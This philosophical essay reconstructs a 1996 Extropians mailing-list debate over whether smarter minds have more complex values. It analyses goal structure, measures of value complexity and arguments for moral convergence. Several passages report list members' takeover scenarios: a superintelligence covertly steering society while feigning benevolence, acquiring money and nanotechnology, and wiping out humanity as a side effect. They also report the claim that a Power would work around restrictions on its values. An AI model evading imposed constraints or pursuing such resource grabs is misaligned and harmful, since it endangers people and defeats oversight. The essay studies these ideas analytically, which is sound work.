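# Whether greater intelligence implies more complex values: the extropian debate of the 1990s

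## The 1996 exchange and what "complex values" means

In December 1996, a few members of an internet mailing list disagreed about whether minds far more intelligent than humans would also have more complex values. People care about many things for their own sake, such as friendship, knowledge, comfort and fairness, and they trade these off in ways that nobody has managed to write down. An earthworm seems to care about far less. If intelligence explains this difference, a mind that exceeds human intelligence by as much as ours exceeds the worm's might have even more complex values. But the smartest people do not obviously want more things, or subtler things, than other people do, which counts against this idea.

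The exchange consists of one disputed sentence, a reply of fewer than three hundred words with only one sentence on the matter, and a second reply of fewer than a hundred words. Nobody defined "complex" or "values". The exchange is interesting for its two comparisons, with animals and with geniuses, which suggest conflicting answers and which one writer made within a few lines.

### The list and its words

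The Extropians list was the email list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to take human beings past their present limits. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members, Max More and T. O. Morrow produced fifty copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The network of readers that grew up around it led to the email list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. Goertzel describes most members as radical libertarians as well as technological optimists. An encyclopedia entry at doc.surf names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the list's members.

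More, a philosopher by training, was the Institute's president. In July 1996, when the list had just moved to a new server with an archive, he posted the movement's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, for newcomers. It defined extropy as a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth" (More, 1996). That autumn, a member named David Musick wrote in *On Being Extropian*, "We value intelligence, creativity, complexity" (Musick, 1996). Because complexity was a term of praise on this list, a subscriber who read that some future mind would have complex values was likely to take it as a compliment to that mind.

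Two further terms came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. A "Power", in his fiction and then on the list, is a mind far beyond human intelligence. The "Singularity" is the moment when such minds arrive. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. More's creed described a milder version, which he attributed only to "some of us", as a time of change so fast and radical that nobody today can accurately foresee life afterwards. List members also spoke of a *strong* Singularity, in which minds beyond ours will be incomprehensible to us in principle, not just faster or better informed. One of the two main figures in the exchange accepted the mild version but rejected the strong one.

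The 1996 exchange was between Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then seventeen. Sullivan wrote from a California Institute of Technology address and signed himself "Twirlip of Greymist", a name adapted from a character in one of Vinge's novels. Four years later, Goertzel called Yudkowsky one of the more interesting young Extropians and described his plan to build a computer smarter than people and let it work out the rest.

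Extropians were already discussing what such a computer would want. In August 1996 More had urged researchers to pay attention to the values and motivations they built into superintelligences, minds that far exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. In *Re: Thinking about the future...*, Anders Sandberg (1996) agreed but thought values might be hard to code. He preferred the novelist David Brin's idea of raising such a machine rather like a human child, so that it acquires human values along the way. In November, Musick (1996) allowed in *Transforming Ourselves* that people might restrain their machines for a while, but he expected the machines to become too smart for that. In *Re: Transforming Ourselves*, Michael Lorrey (1996) answered, "Raise them as our children," and called this an easy problem.

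### The thread "Trans- vs. Non-human"

The thread began in a discussion of whether sex was obsolete, when a member who signed as "banjo" remarked that some people on the list seemed to want to become "not so much Transhuman as non-human". Rich Artym (1996) replied on 21 November, in *Re: Sex as obsolete and "hormone-driven"*, that anyone who goes beyond humanity is by definition non-human to that extent, and that frowning on this showed some intolerance. On 4 December Steve Witham took banjo's side under the new title "Trans- vs. Non-human". In the passage that J. de Lyser (1996) quoted two days later, Witham said he strongly did not want to live with "extra-clever beings" who had rejected what he considered the most important parts of humanity. To him, extropy meant change for the better.

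Most of the criticism was aimed at the word "better". De Lyser, who was new to the list, pointed out that a human quality one person treasures may be a disability to another, and called it "a scary thought" that anyone should impose his own idea of the human essence on others. In *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human*, QueeneMUSE (1996), another newcomer to the argument, wrote that some human qualities are objectively better than others and that transhumans should keep those and shed the rest. Sullivan wanted the term defined. In *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human* (6 December 1996), Sullivan noted that members of the Church of Euthanasia, who hope for fewer humans or none, also believe they are working for a better future, and asked why they are not extropians. In a second message with the same title (8 December 1996), Sullivan wrote that "better" means higher on some scale of value, so the word communicates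 very little until the speaker says which scale.

Up to this point the thread concerned what people ought to value. Then someone made a claim about what powerful minds *would* value, which Yudkowsky quoted late on the evening of 8 December without naming the writer: "Super intelligence need not necessarily come with correspond with [sic] sophistication of values." The writer had added that human experience shows this. Below it Yudkowsky quoted a proposal to leave certain values "inerasably etched on the newborn power". The first remark supports the second, because if intelligence does not bring sophisticated values with it, whoever builds a Power has a reason to put the right values in by hand.

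Yudkowsky answered the first remark in one sentence in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human* (8 December 1996). He wrote that he was not going into detail, but that nobody should be able to read the claim "without sensing a possible flaw", and he did not say what the flaw was.

He devoted the rest of his reply to the proposal, much of it in capitals. He called it the greatest known danger to humanity, beside which nuclear war was not worth mentioning, and said that runaway nanotechnology might at least leave survivors. His argument started from a premise he had defended before, that a Power is ethical to the extent that it can override its own emotions. The proposal would make a single goal, the protection of humans, impossible to erase. He argued that this would interfere with whatever ethical system the Power would otherwise have imposed on itself, and would produce a creature with "the mind of a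 god and the emotional maturity of a flatworm". At some point the creature would start looking for ways around the restriction. Its designers could hardly hope to win a contest inside its own mind, and once free it might turn on humanity.

Yudkowsky also disliked the case in which the restriction held. He thought a mind with one goal above all others might become a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge, and he cited "With Folded Hands", Jack Williamson's story about robots that guard people from harm so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

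Nearly all of this is about control, and the little that touches on complexity is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's hint at an unnamed flaw does not commit him to the view that more intelligent creatures have more complex values, though that is the obvious way to read it. Six days earlier, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (2 December 1996), he had argued that a sufficiently smart Power would search for one ultimate goal, the "Meaning of Life", and interpret all its other goals in terms of that one. In at least one good sense, such a mind would have simpler values than a human being.

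Sullivan set out the flaw the next afternoon in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human* (9 December 1996). Humans obviously have "a wider complex of values than animals", he wrote, so one might well expect entities beyond humans to have still more complex values that we could not understand. He noted that this expectation is part of the strong Singularity. But he had seen no evidence that human geniuses have more complex values than other humans, and since he held that Powers would be *in principle* on our level, they need not be any more ethically complex than we are. He added that "having complex values doesn't imply being ethical". He also found talk of the greatest known danger to humanity rather extreme.

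Sullivan made both the animal comparison and the genius comparison in one post, and he offered the animal comparison as a concession. Which comparison is relevant depends on whether the step from a human to a Power is more like the step from a dog to its owner or the step from the owner to Isaac Newton. Sullivan leaned toward the genius comparison because of a separate argument that human minds may already have crossed the last important threshold, which he had illustrated with a ladder of programming languages in *Re: Singularity-worship* (3 December 1996).

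His conclusion is also modest. He wrote that Powers "needn't" be more complex, which leaves open whether some would be. He wrote "I have seen no evidence," but did not claim that anyone had looked for it.

### Goals and means

The posts use "values" loosely, and the answer to the question can depend on which kind of goal the word covers. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. For most people, money is an instrumental goal and freedom from pain is a final one. If "values" covers both kinds, more intelligent creatures clearly have more complex values, because they make longer plans with more parts, so the claim is interesting only if it is about final goals.

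A chess program has a simple final goal, but its play is complex. The goal is to score as well as possible, with 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. In pursuing it, the program tucks its king behind a row of pawns, gives up a bishop for control of an open file and prepares a breakthrough twenty moves ahead. A spectator who tried to infer its values from its play might list safe kings, open files, passed pawns and queens worth about nine pawns apiece. But these are all instrumental to the score, so the program gives up its queen when doing so forces checkmate.

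In the giveaway variant of chess, the first player to lose all his pieces wins. Only the final goal and a few rules have changed, but a program that could search deeply enough would now reverse most of the notebook's entries and try to lose its queen early. A real program that stores the worth of each piece as a fixed number would need new numbers, which shows that instrumental goals, once stored, can look very much like final ones. A stronger chess program has more intricate plans than a weaker one but exactly the same goal, so intricate behaviour is poor evidence of intricate values. Bostrom later used the name *orthogonality thesis* for the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

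The distinction was familiar on the list, though not everyone applied it well. In November a member reviewed his own "sub-goals" and concluded that they all contributed to "the biggie", survival. If he was right, his final values were about as simple as the chess program's. He reasoned that a taste for exploring and for new knowledge had helped our ancestors survive. But that explains where the taste came from, not what a person who has it wants the exploring for. Someone who risks her life crawling into a flooded cave is plainly not doing it to live longer. Natural selection has no goals of its own, yet it can produce creatures who want many things for their own sake.

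In *Re: Survival ethic (U-Prime)* (22 November 1996), Yudkowsky quoted this member and made a different objection. He called survival an "archaic, destructive, and unpleasant imperative" that no Power would bother to keep. This objection concerns which goals a Power would drop, and does not refute the claim that all human goals reduce to one.

A rough test for telling the two kinds apart is to ask whether people would still want something if it no longer got them anything else. Most people would stop wanting money if it could no longer buy anything, but most would still want friends who could no longer do anything useful for them. The test works tolerably well on people but much less well on dogs, because dogs can't answer hypothetical questions.

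### Three measures of complexity

The *complexity of values* can now be defined fairly precisely as how much it takes to state an agent's final goals and the trade-offs among them. This definition still needs a unit of measurement, and there are at least three candidates.

The simplest measure is the number of final goals, leaving out any that reduce to another. A strict hedonist, who wants only pleasure, scores one. A *value pluralist*, who has many final goals that don't reduce to one another, scores higher. Sullivan's phrase "a wider complex of values" sounds like this measure. Its weakness is that the total depends on how finely the person counting divides the goals. Friendship could count as one goal, or as several, such as loyalty, conversation and shared memories. The count also leaves out how people make trade-offs. Two people who want the same ten things both score ten, even if one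 follows a crude fixed ranking and the other pays close attention to circumstances.

A second measure of the complexity of an agent's values is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that takes any two outcomes and returns the one the agent prefers. Mathematicians call this kind of quantity Kolmogorov complexity. It covers goals and trade-offs together, as the definition requires, and it does not depend on how anyone divides up friendship.

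No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest description. Finding one description shows that the shortest is no longer than that, but there is no general way to show that a still shorter one does not exist. The length also depends on the language used. Moving from one programming language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between them, but that amount can be large, so it makes sense to compare two agents only in the same language. Ordinary English is especially misleading. "Maximise happiness" is two words long because the reader already knows what happiness is. A program would have to spell that out, which might take up nearly all of its length.

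The third measure counts interactions, the cases in which the worth of one thing depends on the presence of another. It is the easiest to work through with numbers. For example, an agent might judge outcomes by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody is in pain, whether that person chose what happened, whether friends are present, and whether anyone learned anything. We can label the features x₁ to x₁₀, each equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

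If the features simply add up, the value of an outcome is

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

and ten weights describe the agent completely. Say that pain has a weight of −4 and choice a weight of +1. Then pain that somebody has chosen comes out at −3. But perhaps the agent thinks that the pain of a marathon runner, who chose it, hardly matters, and would put it at −1. No choice of the two separate weights can give all three figures. The agent needs a further weight of +2 that applies only when pain and choice occur together.

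Ten features form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), so an agent whose values include every pairwise interaction needs 10 + 45 = 55 weights. Some judgements depend on three features at once. For example, chosen pain may matter even less when the runner's friends are there to cheer. There are 120 triples, 210 sets of four, and so on up to the single set of all ten. Including every interaction brings the total to 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023 weights.

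Counting outcomes gives the same figure. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different outcomes. An agent who judged each outcome separately, with no pattern, would need 1,023 numbers, because only differences between outcomes affect its choices and one outcome can be set at zero.

These totals grow at very different rates. If the number of features rises from ten to twenty, the additive agent needs 20 weights, the pairwise agent 210 and the agent with every interaction 1,048,575. Most of the room for complexity therefore comes from how goals combine, and a longer list of goals adds comparatively little on its own.

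The three measures can disagree. Suppose an agent likes an outcome exactly when an *odd number* of the ten features are present. In the notation above, all 1,023 of its weights are nonzero: +1 for each feature alone, −2 for each pair, +4 for each triple, and so on to −512 for all ten together. By the count of interactions, no agent with ten features could be more complex. Yet one short sentence states its preferences in full, and a program could compute them in one line. Suppose instead that an agent's ten features add up, with arbitrary twelve-digit numbers as weights. This agent has no interactions, but a full statement of its preferences will usually run to about 120 digits, because a random string of digits has no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

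The difference matters especially when comparing a genius with other people. A genius and her neighbour might have the same ten final goals, but she uses 55 weights for them and he uses ten. Somebody who counted only goals would report no evidence of greater complexity, as Sullivan did, and would miss the considerable evidence in how her goals interact. "Sophistication", the word that started the argument, arguably fits a count of interactions better than a count of goals. A sophisticated judge of wine has an opinion of the acidity that depends on the sugar, though she doesn't want more things from a bottle than other drinkers do.

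### Better values and values we could understand

None of these measures assesses whether values are good. A man carrying on a family feud may want to avenge insults going back to his grandfather, with different rules for cousins by marriage, public slights and funerals. His final goals may well take longer to state than those of a nurse who mainly wants her patients to suffer less. Sullivan makes this point in closing, saying that complex values need not be ethical. It is the most secure claim in the exchange, since it requires no facts about animals, geniuses or Powers. Likewise, evidence that a superintelligence would have simple values would not show that they were bad.

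Sullivan also conflated complexity with incomprehensibility when he wrote of "more complex values which we can't understand". Complexity can make values hard to understand, since a person might have to learn 1,023 weights, but someone with enough paper and patience could work through even a long list of familiar items. The strong Singularity needs a different obstacle to understanding. Sullivan disputed one such obstacle thirteen minutes after his post on values, in another post titled *Re: Singularity-worship* (9 December 1996). He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had described Powers with "semantic primitives that our brains are inadequate to comprehend". A semantic primitive here is a concept that a mind does not build out of simpler ones. If a Power had a single final goal that could only be stated using a primitive we couldn't comprehend, we couldn't understand the goal, even though it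 would be as simple as possible in the Power's own language.

Understanding a value is also different from holding it. A historian with no religious belief may be able to state a monk's vows, explain which gives way when two conflict, and predict what he will do when a sick traveller knocks during prayers, all without sharing his values. Sullivan easily understood what the Church of Euthanasia hoped for. A Power might likewise understand human values and every interaction among them while having only one goal of its own, so we could not infer how complex its own values were from the complexity of those it understood. Anyone who argues that a mind with broad knowledge will also have broad values has to explain why understanding a value would lead the mind to hold it.

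People can also hold a value without being able to state it. On 31 December Witham returned to the complaint that he had never defined "non-human". In *"Non-human" as derogatory* (1996) he declined to define it, calling the demand for definitions a bad habit of discussion. He appealed instead to the "chilling feeling of recognition" that the phrase ought to produce in anyone who shared his values. He wrote that what he valued about humanness was a big subject and that he was "a bit of a nerd" when it came to explaining it. Sullivan could fairly reply that this left the scale of value as undefined as before. But if human values have a very long shortest description, even a person who holds them would struggle to write them out in an email. We can't tell from Witham's message whether he had that difficulty or had not thought the matter through.

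## The view that values grow more intricate as minds grow

Sullivan spent two sentences on the comparison with animals before he turned to his doubts about it. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans have a wider range of values than other animals.
2. They have this wider range because they are more intelligent.
3. The relation between intelligence and range of values continues above the human level.
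4. Powers will be far more intelligent than humans.

So Powers will have more complex values than humans have.

The first and third premises would have seemed natural to most readers of the list. More's creed described evolution as a series of ascending stages. Chemical reactions led to tropisms, the automatic responses by which a plant bends toward light, then to instinct and conditioned responses, conscious learning, and human concepts. Extropians hoped to add posthumanity at the top. At each stage a creature can want more than at the stage before. A rat can learn to want the lever that brings food, and a person can want her grandchildren to think well of her after her death. More was describing how creatures control their behaviour, not how many values they have, but anyone who pictured evolution this way would expect posthumans to want still more.

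Two years later, members of the list examined such comparisons more closely. In the discussion of the Singularity by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge guessed that the change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or perhaps between a goldfish and a human. Hal Finney considered a more extreme analogy, in which posthumans are to us as we are to insects. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand us is poor evidence that we would fail to understand posthumans. To make the analogy work, he credited insects with a fairly detailed model of the world, built in by evolution, and noted that butterflies that avoid large animals predict human behavior well enough for their own purposes.

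Extrapolating about values requires the same care. If insects want nothing, the step from insects to humans is the first appearance of values, which doesn't establish a trend toward more complex ones. Mammals are a better starting point. A dog cares about food, warmth, play and particular people, and its owner cares about all of these and much more.

### Why a mind that represents more might want more

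The extrapolation would be much stronger with a mechanism behind it, and an obvious candidate is that a mind that can represent more things can care about more things. An agent can't want something for its own sake unless it can represent it, which means at least telling it apart from other things. A dog, for example, can't want a stranger to have a fair trial, because it has no concept of a trial.

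If an agent's values can give a separate weight to each feature and each combination of features, every additional yes-or-no feature it can distinguish slightly more than doubles the number of weights. A modest gain in what a mind can represent could therefore allow a very large gain in the complexity of its values.

But the number of things a mind can represent sets only an upper limit on how complex its values can be. A paint chemist may distinguish forty shades of white and care about none of them outside work. Stronger chess programs distinguish more features of a position than weaker ones but have the same goal. Anyone who defends the extrapolation also needs to explain why a mind that can represent more things would care about more of them.

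Everyday life offers some evidence for that link. People who learn to tell one warbler from another often begin to care whether a particular species comes back in spring. However, these people were already curious and capable of attachment, and their new knowledge gave them more to be curious about and attached to. A mind without either trait could learn to identify every warbler in Europe and not care if they all died out.

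Foresight might add complexity in another way. A small child can value both honesty and kindness without any rule for choosing between them, until she realises that a true remark about her grandmother's cooking will hurt. Now she needs a trade-off, probably one with exceptions. A mind that foresees more consequences will find more such conflicts, and may need many more interaction weights to settle them. This is probably the best version of the mechanism, because it makes values more complex without adding new final goals. It works only for an agent that starts with at least two final goals, since a strict hedonist who foresaw everything would face harder calculations but no conflicts between values.

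### Values that people cannot yet appreciate

If a Power did have additional values, people might not recognise them as values. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Transhumanist Values* that such values may exist. Chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies or the subtleties of human relationships. Bostrom suggested that we may be equally unable to form a realistic intuitive idea of what a "posthuman", a radically enhanced human, would think and care about. Human ways of living take up only a "minute subspace" of what the laws of physics allow, and he thought it not far-fetched that the rest contains some extremely valuable ways to live.

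The obstacle he had in mind is milder than the one in the strong Singularity, where posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence of ours could express. He compared it to visualising a 200-dimensional hypersphere, which people can't do because they lack the brainpower. Mathematicians still know a lot about such objects, for instance that about 87 percent of the volume of a solid 200-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 1 percent of its radius. People might likewise learn a lot about a posthuman's values without any feeling for what it is like to hold them.

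Bostrom argued that something can be a value for us even if we can't appreciate it. He drew on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, string quartets are already a value for a man who has never heard one, if he would want to love them once he knew them thoroughly and had thought clearly about it. Some posthuman ways of life might be values for us in the same sense. Bostrom was partly trying to reassure his readers that exploring such lives would not mean abandoning what they care about now.

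This supports the extrapolation less than one might expect. On Lewis's theory, the enhanced person discovers values she had all along. Her conscious wants become more complex, but what counts as a value for her stays the same, because her original dispositions fixed it. Those dispositions are also human, and a Power built from scratch could be perfectly acquainted with string quartets without wanting to want them.

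Bostrom also claimed only that such values may exist, and he acknowledged how little anyone knows about the question. He wrote that if Beethoven and Goethe had lived on in good health, they might have reached levels of maturity that we can barely imagine, or turned into "rigid old grumps".

### Forste's damping argument

In September 1996, three months before Sullivan's post, a member named Eric Watt Forste used this view to argue that a sufficiently powerful mind would be fairly safe because it would have many values.

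The thread, "Thinking about the future", had turned to what would restrain a superintelligence. When More urged researchers to attend to the values they built in, Hanson (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, replied that More attributed too much to values and too little to social institutions. He observed that tall people have not slaughtered short people, and that this has little to do with how much tall people like short people. In a second post, he added that legal and military deterrence works across a wide variety of values. In the worst case, he wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it."

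On 3 September, Bostrom (1996) asked in *Re: Thinking about the future...* what would happen if a superintelligence were actively malicious. People could switch off a moderately clever machine in a laboratory, but transhumanists were discussing one perhaps a million times faster than a human brain. Such a machine might steer a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing to care about everyone's welfare. Bostrom thought its power to do this would depend on how many regularities of psychology and sociology were left for it to discover, and on how close humanity already was to some disaster, such as an escaped virus or growing hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that a single malicious superintelligence could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

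Hanson granted that people would be at the mercy of one "mean super-AI" if the rest of the world were far behind, but he expected several AIs at similar levels, which could police one another. Bostrom answered the next day that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it would win before anyone knew there was a contest. He added that if progress were slower, later AIs might in effect be the first one's offspring and inherit its values.

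In his reply to Bostrom, Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, accepted that a superintelligence might well have the power to destroy humanity, but doubted that it would come to want to. He argued, roughly, that a superintelligence will have many projects, and that destroying human civilisation would interfere with the many projects it could help with. When one basic value conflicts with many others, the others tend to weaken it. Forste thought superintelligence would probably strengthen this process, so any desire to destroy humanity would quickly fade.

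He supported the step about damping with a comparison to bloodlust. He suggested that people may have some basic appetite for violence, but that most have stronger desires for sex, money and "power-by-consent", which violence serves badly in a modern society. He allowed that a superintelligence could succeed in destroying civilisation if that were its primary value and project.

Forste then described a mind that he thought we would have little reason to fear. It would be a "true value pluralist", so ambitious and powerful that it would be bored unless it was carrying out many "orthogonal" projects at once. He meant that the projects were independent of one another; Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis is a different claim. He believed that many of the brightest humans so far fit this description. He also wondered whether he was refusing to see a danger, and asked for solid counterarguments.

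A small calculation shows how damping is supposed to work. Suppose that destroying humanity is worth 5 units to a superintelligence, and that having humans around adds 0.3 units to each of its other projects. If it has ten other projects, destroying humanity costs it 3 units and gains it 5, so it goes ahead. If it has twenty, the cost rises to 6 and it leaves humanity alone. In general, it spares humanity when

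n × h > D

where n is the number of other projects, h is the average net benefit that humans bring to each, and D is the worth of destroying them. As long as h is positive, Forste is right that more projects make the mind safer.

It is ambiguous whether a damped value is outweighed by the mind's other values or removed by them. If it is outweighed, it is still there and could prevail when circumstances change. Forste's example suggests this reading, since he thought the strength of damping in people depended on how much violence was routine around them. If it is removed, the mind has fewer final goals than before. A superintelligence that was especially good at removing clashing values might therefore end up with simpler values as it became safer. This fits poorly with the view that greater minds have more complex values, although the superintelligence would still have many projects.

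### Whether the other projects need people

The damping argument fails if h is not positive, and Forste had defended the benefits of human cooperation elsewhere. In late August he compared humanity to the Web, in a passage that *Re: The SI That Ate Chicago* (Clemmensen, 1996) quotes. He argued that most people look something up before working it out alone, and that a superintelligence would probably solve more problems by cooperating with human researchers than by eating them.

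About an hour before his post on damping, Forste gave a fuller defence, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that a superintelligence alone can only compute. To do anything else it needs sensors and limbs, which five billion human beings already had. People also know countless local facts about resources, and no central planner can collect them all. Market prices let others act on this knowledge without having to learn it themselves. Forste recommended that anybody worried about superintelligence look for flaws in Hayek's arguments before building one. His argument suited the list's libertarian views. According to More's creed, price signals carry more information than any person or organisation could gather.

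Dan Clemmensen, who wrote more about this danger than anyone else in the thread, agreed that a superintelligence would cooperate at first, but he thought the period would be short. He argued that working with humans requires contracts and management, and that a superintelligence could soon do better with machines of its own. In its position, he said, he would increase his own intelligence, gain control of a large amount of money, and solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology. Then he would order machine tools, hire people to build the first assemblers, and let these replicate into whatever sensors, limbs and computers he wanted. Within weeks the system would have more of all three than the whole of humanity. It could work out most local knowledge from first principles and get much of the rest by uploading people who consented.

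Clemmensen's objection does not depend on speed, though there is reason to be cautious about his "weeks", since he also wrongly expected a superintelligence within a decade. Hayek's argument is about planners who are no cleverer than the people they plan for and have no better means of gathering information. It does not show that human knowledge would remain worth the trouble of keeping humans no matter how capable the planner became.

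Clemmensen also directly answered the passage about the value pluralist on 4 September, less than a day after Forste had asked for counterarguments. He could think of many goals that would be best served by as much computing capacity as possible, and a superintelligence with such goals might turn all available resources into computers, "wiping out humanity as a trivial side effect." On 30 August he had given an example in which a superintelligence gathers up all the mass in the solar system, including the Sun, to build computing units, and had remarked that this was likely to be unhealthy for the humans.

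Here h is negative, because human beings now take up matter and energy that the projects could use. If h is −0.1 and there are twenty projects, the superintelligence loses 2 units by leaving humanity in place. With forty projects, it loses 4. Each additional project gives it another reason to remove people. It would do so even if D were zero, so the argument no longer depends on malice. Another member, who signed as Nadia Reed Raven St Crow, could not see why an AI would be malicious, but found this scenario easy to imagine. She compared it to people paving over a forest to build a city.

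Having many values does not protect against this, because very different final goals can share an instrumental goal. A mind that wants to prove theorems, compose music and map the galaxy has three final goals, and more computing power helps with all of them. Clemmensen had predicted in August that greater intelligence would be an intermediate goal on the way to almost any other. Two hours before Forste's post on damping, he had concluded that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity as a side effect "unless the AI has the active preservation of humanity as a goal". He hoped that it would find some compelling reason to be nice to people, but admitted that he had no utilitarian argument to offer it.

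Forste could still argue that the more final goals a mind has, the likelier it is that at least one requires living human beings. If each goal independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, a mind with ten goals would have about a 10 percent chance of including one, and a mind with a hundred goals about a 63 percent chance. This offers only limited comfort, because the goal would have to be strong enough to outweigh the value of the matter and energy that people use. It would also have to be the right sort of goal, since a mind could satisfy an interest in living humans by keeping a few hundred of them as an exhibit.

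### The premise that carries the most weight

Forste never explained where a superintelligence would get its many projects. In his human example, bloodlust competes with desires for sex, money and power, but intelligence is not the source of those desires, since less intelligent animals also want mates and rank.

The extrapolation does contain an answer in its second premise, that humans have a wider range of values *because* they are more intelligent. Most of the argument depends on this premise. If intelligence produces values, we can reasonably expect more intelligence to produce more of them, unless the relation levels off near the human level, as Sullivan believed. But the gap between dogs and people tells us little about Powers if something else produced those values.

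Humans also differ from dogs in having language, very long childhoods and thousands of years of accumulated culture, any of which could explain why human values are more complex. *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, a post on SL4, a later mailing list about superintelligence, attributed much of the human mind's messiness to evolution, which it said had built us "to play social games, not solve logic problems". The post was about biases and self-image, but the explanation extends easily to final goals. Loyalty, gratitude, revenge and the wish for a good name make sense for creatures who depend on neighbours who remember how they were treated. A Power that had never depended on anybody might be brilliant and have none of these values.

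Comparing dogs with people cannot settle which explanation is right, because they differ in all these other things as well as in intelligence. It would help more to look at clever animals that live mostly alone, or at people who differ in intelligence but share nearly everything else. Forste and Sullivan both looked at people, and their impressions differed. Forste saw the brightest people pursuing many independent projects at once, while Sullivan saw no evidence that geniuses had more complex values than anybody else. Both could be right, since a person can pursue a dozen projects for the same two or three reasons.

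## The view that an intelligent mind would reason its way to one ethics

In the winter of 1996–97, Yudkowsky set out a theory of goals on the Extropians list. He concluded from it that a Power would ultimately have one reason for everything it did, and that every Power would find the same reason. He was defending a version of *moral convergence*, the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds would reason their way to the same ethics. He later rejected it, and much of his work since has rested on the opposite view.

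### Values, justifications and the Meaning of Life

On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky wrote that every goal has a value, which is how much the mind wants it, and a justification, which is whatever further goal it serves. In his example, a person crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. Checking such chains is useful because a person who already has a tissue at hand has no reason to cross the room.

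Two months later, in a message to a list member named John K. Clark, Yudkowsky turned this into a toy computer program. Survival has a stored value of 700, reproduction 400 and embarrassment −300. Dressing properly has no stored value, so the program works one out from the goals it affects, with a weight of 0.32 for reproduction and −0.74 for embarrassment:

0.32 × 400 + (−0.74) × (−300) = 128 + 222 = 350

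The first three goals have values but no justifications. Yudkowsky thought human goals are like this. Nearly every chain ends in a goal that evolution built in, or one that we picked up from our upbringing and haven't questioned yet. Evolution explains why we dislike itching, but in his view it doesn't justify the dislike.

A mind that questioned all its goals would therefore find that nothing supported them. He expected it to look for a goal that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, which causes everything else and has no cause. He didn't claim to know what it was, and proposed that until somebody found it, the "Interim Meaning" was to find it through the Singularity. He thought a Power could follow the same reasoning.

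On 14 December, in a thread on vegetarianism, Yudkowsky argued that even a mind with no goals would get this far. He imagined a perfect reasoner that gives no goal any value in advance, and asked whether it would ever correctly give one a positive value. His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some goal has positive value, though the reasoner doesn't know which.
2. Finding out which goal it is would help to achieve it.
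3. So finding out has positive value too.

The true Meaning of Life would be a goal that the same reasoner could reach without having to suppose anything.

### Why he expected Powers to be ethical

In November 1996, Yudkowsky distinguished sharply between ethics, which a mind could deduce, and morality, which he described as a set of instincts left over from tribal life and put in the same class as racism and self-righteousness. He thought Powers would discard these instincts, deduce the Meaning of Life and build their motivations around it. Because they would all reach the same conclusion, they would share one "observer-symmetrical" ethical system. The right side of any dispute would be so obvious that disputes would never start. If human life had any true meaning, the Powers would see it at once, and would upload and upgrade humans.

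This also explains why he attacked the idea of "inerasably etched" values on 8 December. In his theory, a fixed law is like an instinct, a goal that has a value but no justification, and a law that nothing could override would outrank even the Meaning of Life. By the end of the month, a correspondent was quoting his advice on machines back to him: "give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose."

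However, a Power that was ethical in this sense would be safe for humans only if human lives had objective meaning. If they had none, he wrote on 3 December, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for "spare atoms". He believed that human lives did have meaning, and said this belief did not rest entirely on faith, "but the rest is unpublished."

The theory predicts that Powers built by different people will want the same thing. If values instead grew more complex with intelligence, each Power could have its own intricate set of wants. The theory also implies that a Power would have fewer final goals than we do, and in that sense simpler values.

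A single goal can still take a long time to state. In *Ethical Groundings*, Yudkowsky (1997) guessed that the Meaning of Life, whatever it was, could probably be viewed as a complex system or a body of information. He also described an earlier candidate, "The basic good is new ideas," from which he had derived support for individualism, critical thinking, space exploration, science fiction and the enhancement of intelligence. Like the chess program's open files and safe kings, these were all means to a single end. Sandberg valued complex systems as a basic good. Yudkowsky replied that an ecology is so much less complex than one human brain that he would happily destroy a biosphere without sentient life to save one person.

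### Can a goal justify itself?

One correspondent told Yudkowsky that "self-justifying" was an empty word. He argued that justification is a relation between two different things, so if anything can justify itself, everything can. Yudkowsky answered on 5 December that the same argument would show that if one sentence refers to itself, all sentences do. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the word has a meaning, not that anything self-justifying exists. "The largest prime number" also has a clear meaning, though there is no such number. Yudkowsky's own example of something self-justifying was the reason why anything exists at all, and nobody has found that reason.

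His toy program makes the difficulty easier to see. If we set the stored values to zero, so that the mind starts with a clean slate, every other goal comes out at zero as well, because the chains have nothing to pass along. Now suppose that a goal lists itself as its own justification, with weight w. Its value v has to satisfy

v = w × v

v must be 0 unless w is exactly 1, in which case any number works, −700 as well as 700. (The program as written would call itself until it crashed.) The equation is also the same whatever the goal is, so collecting bottle caps satisfies it as easily as seeking truth. Yudkowsky called the program "ridiculously simplified", and a better theory might single out one goal and one value, but his argument needed a way to do that and he didn't provide one in his posts.

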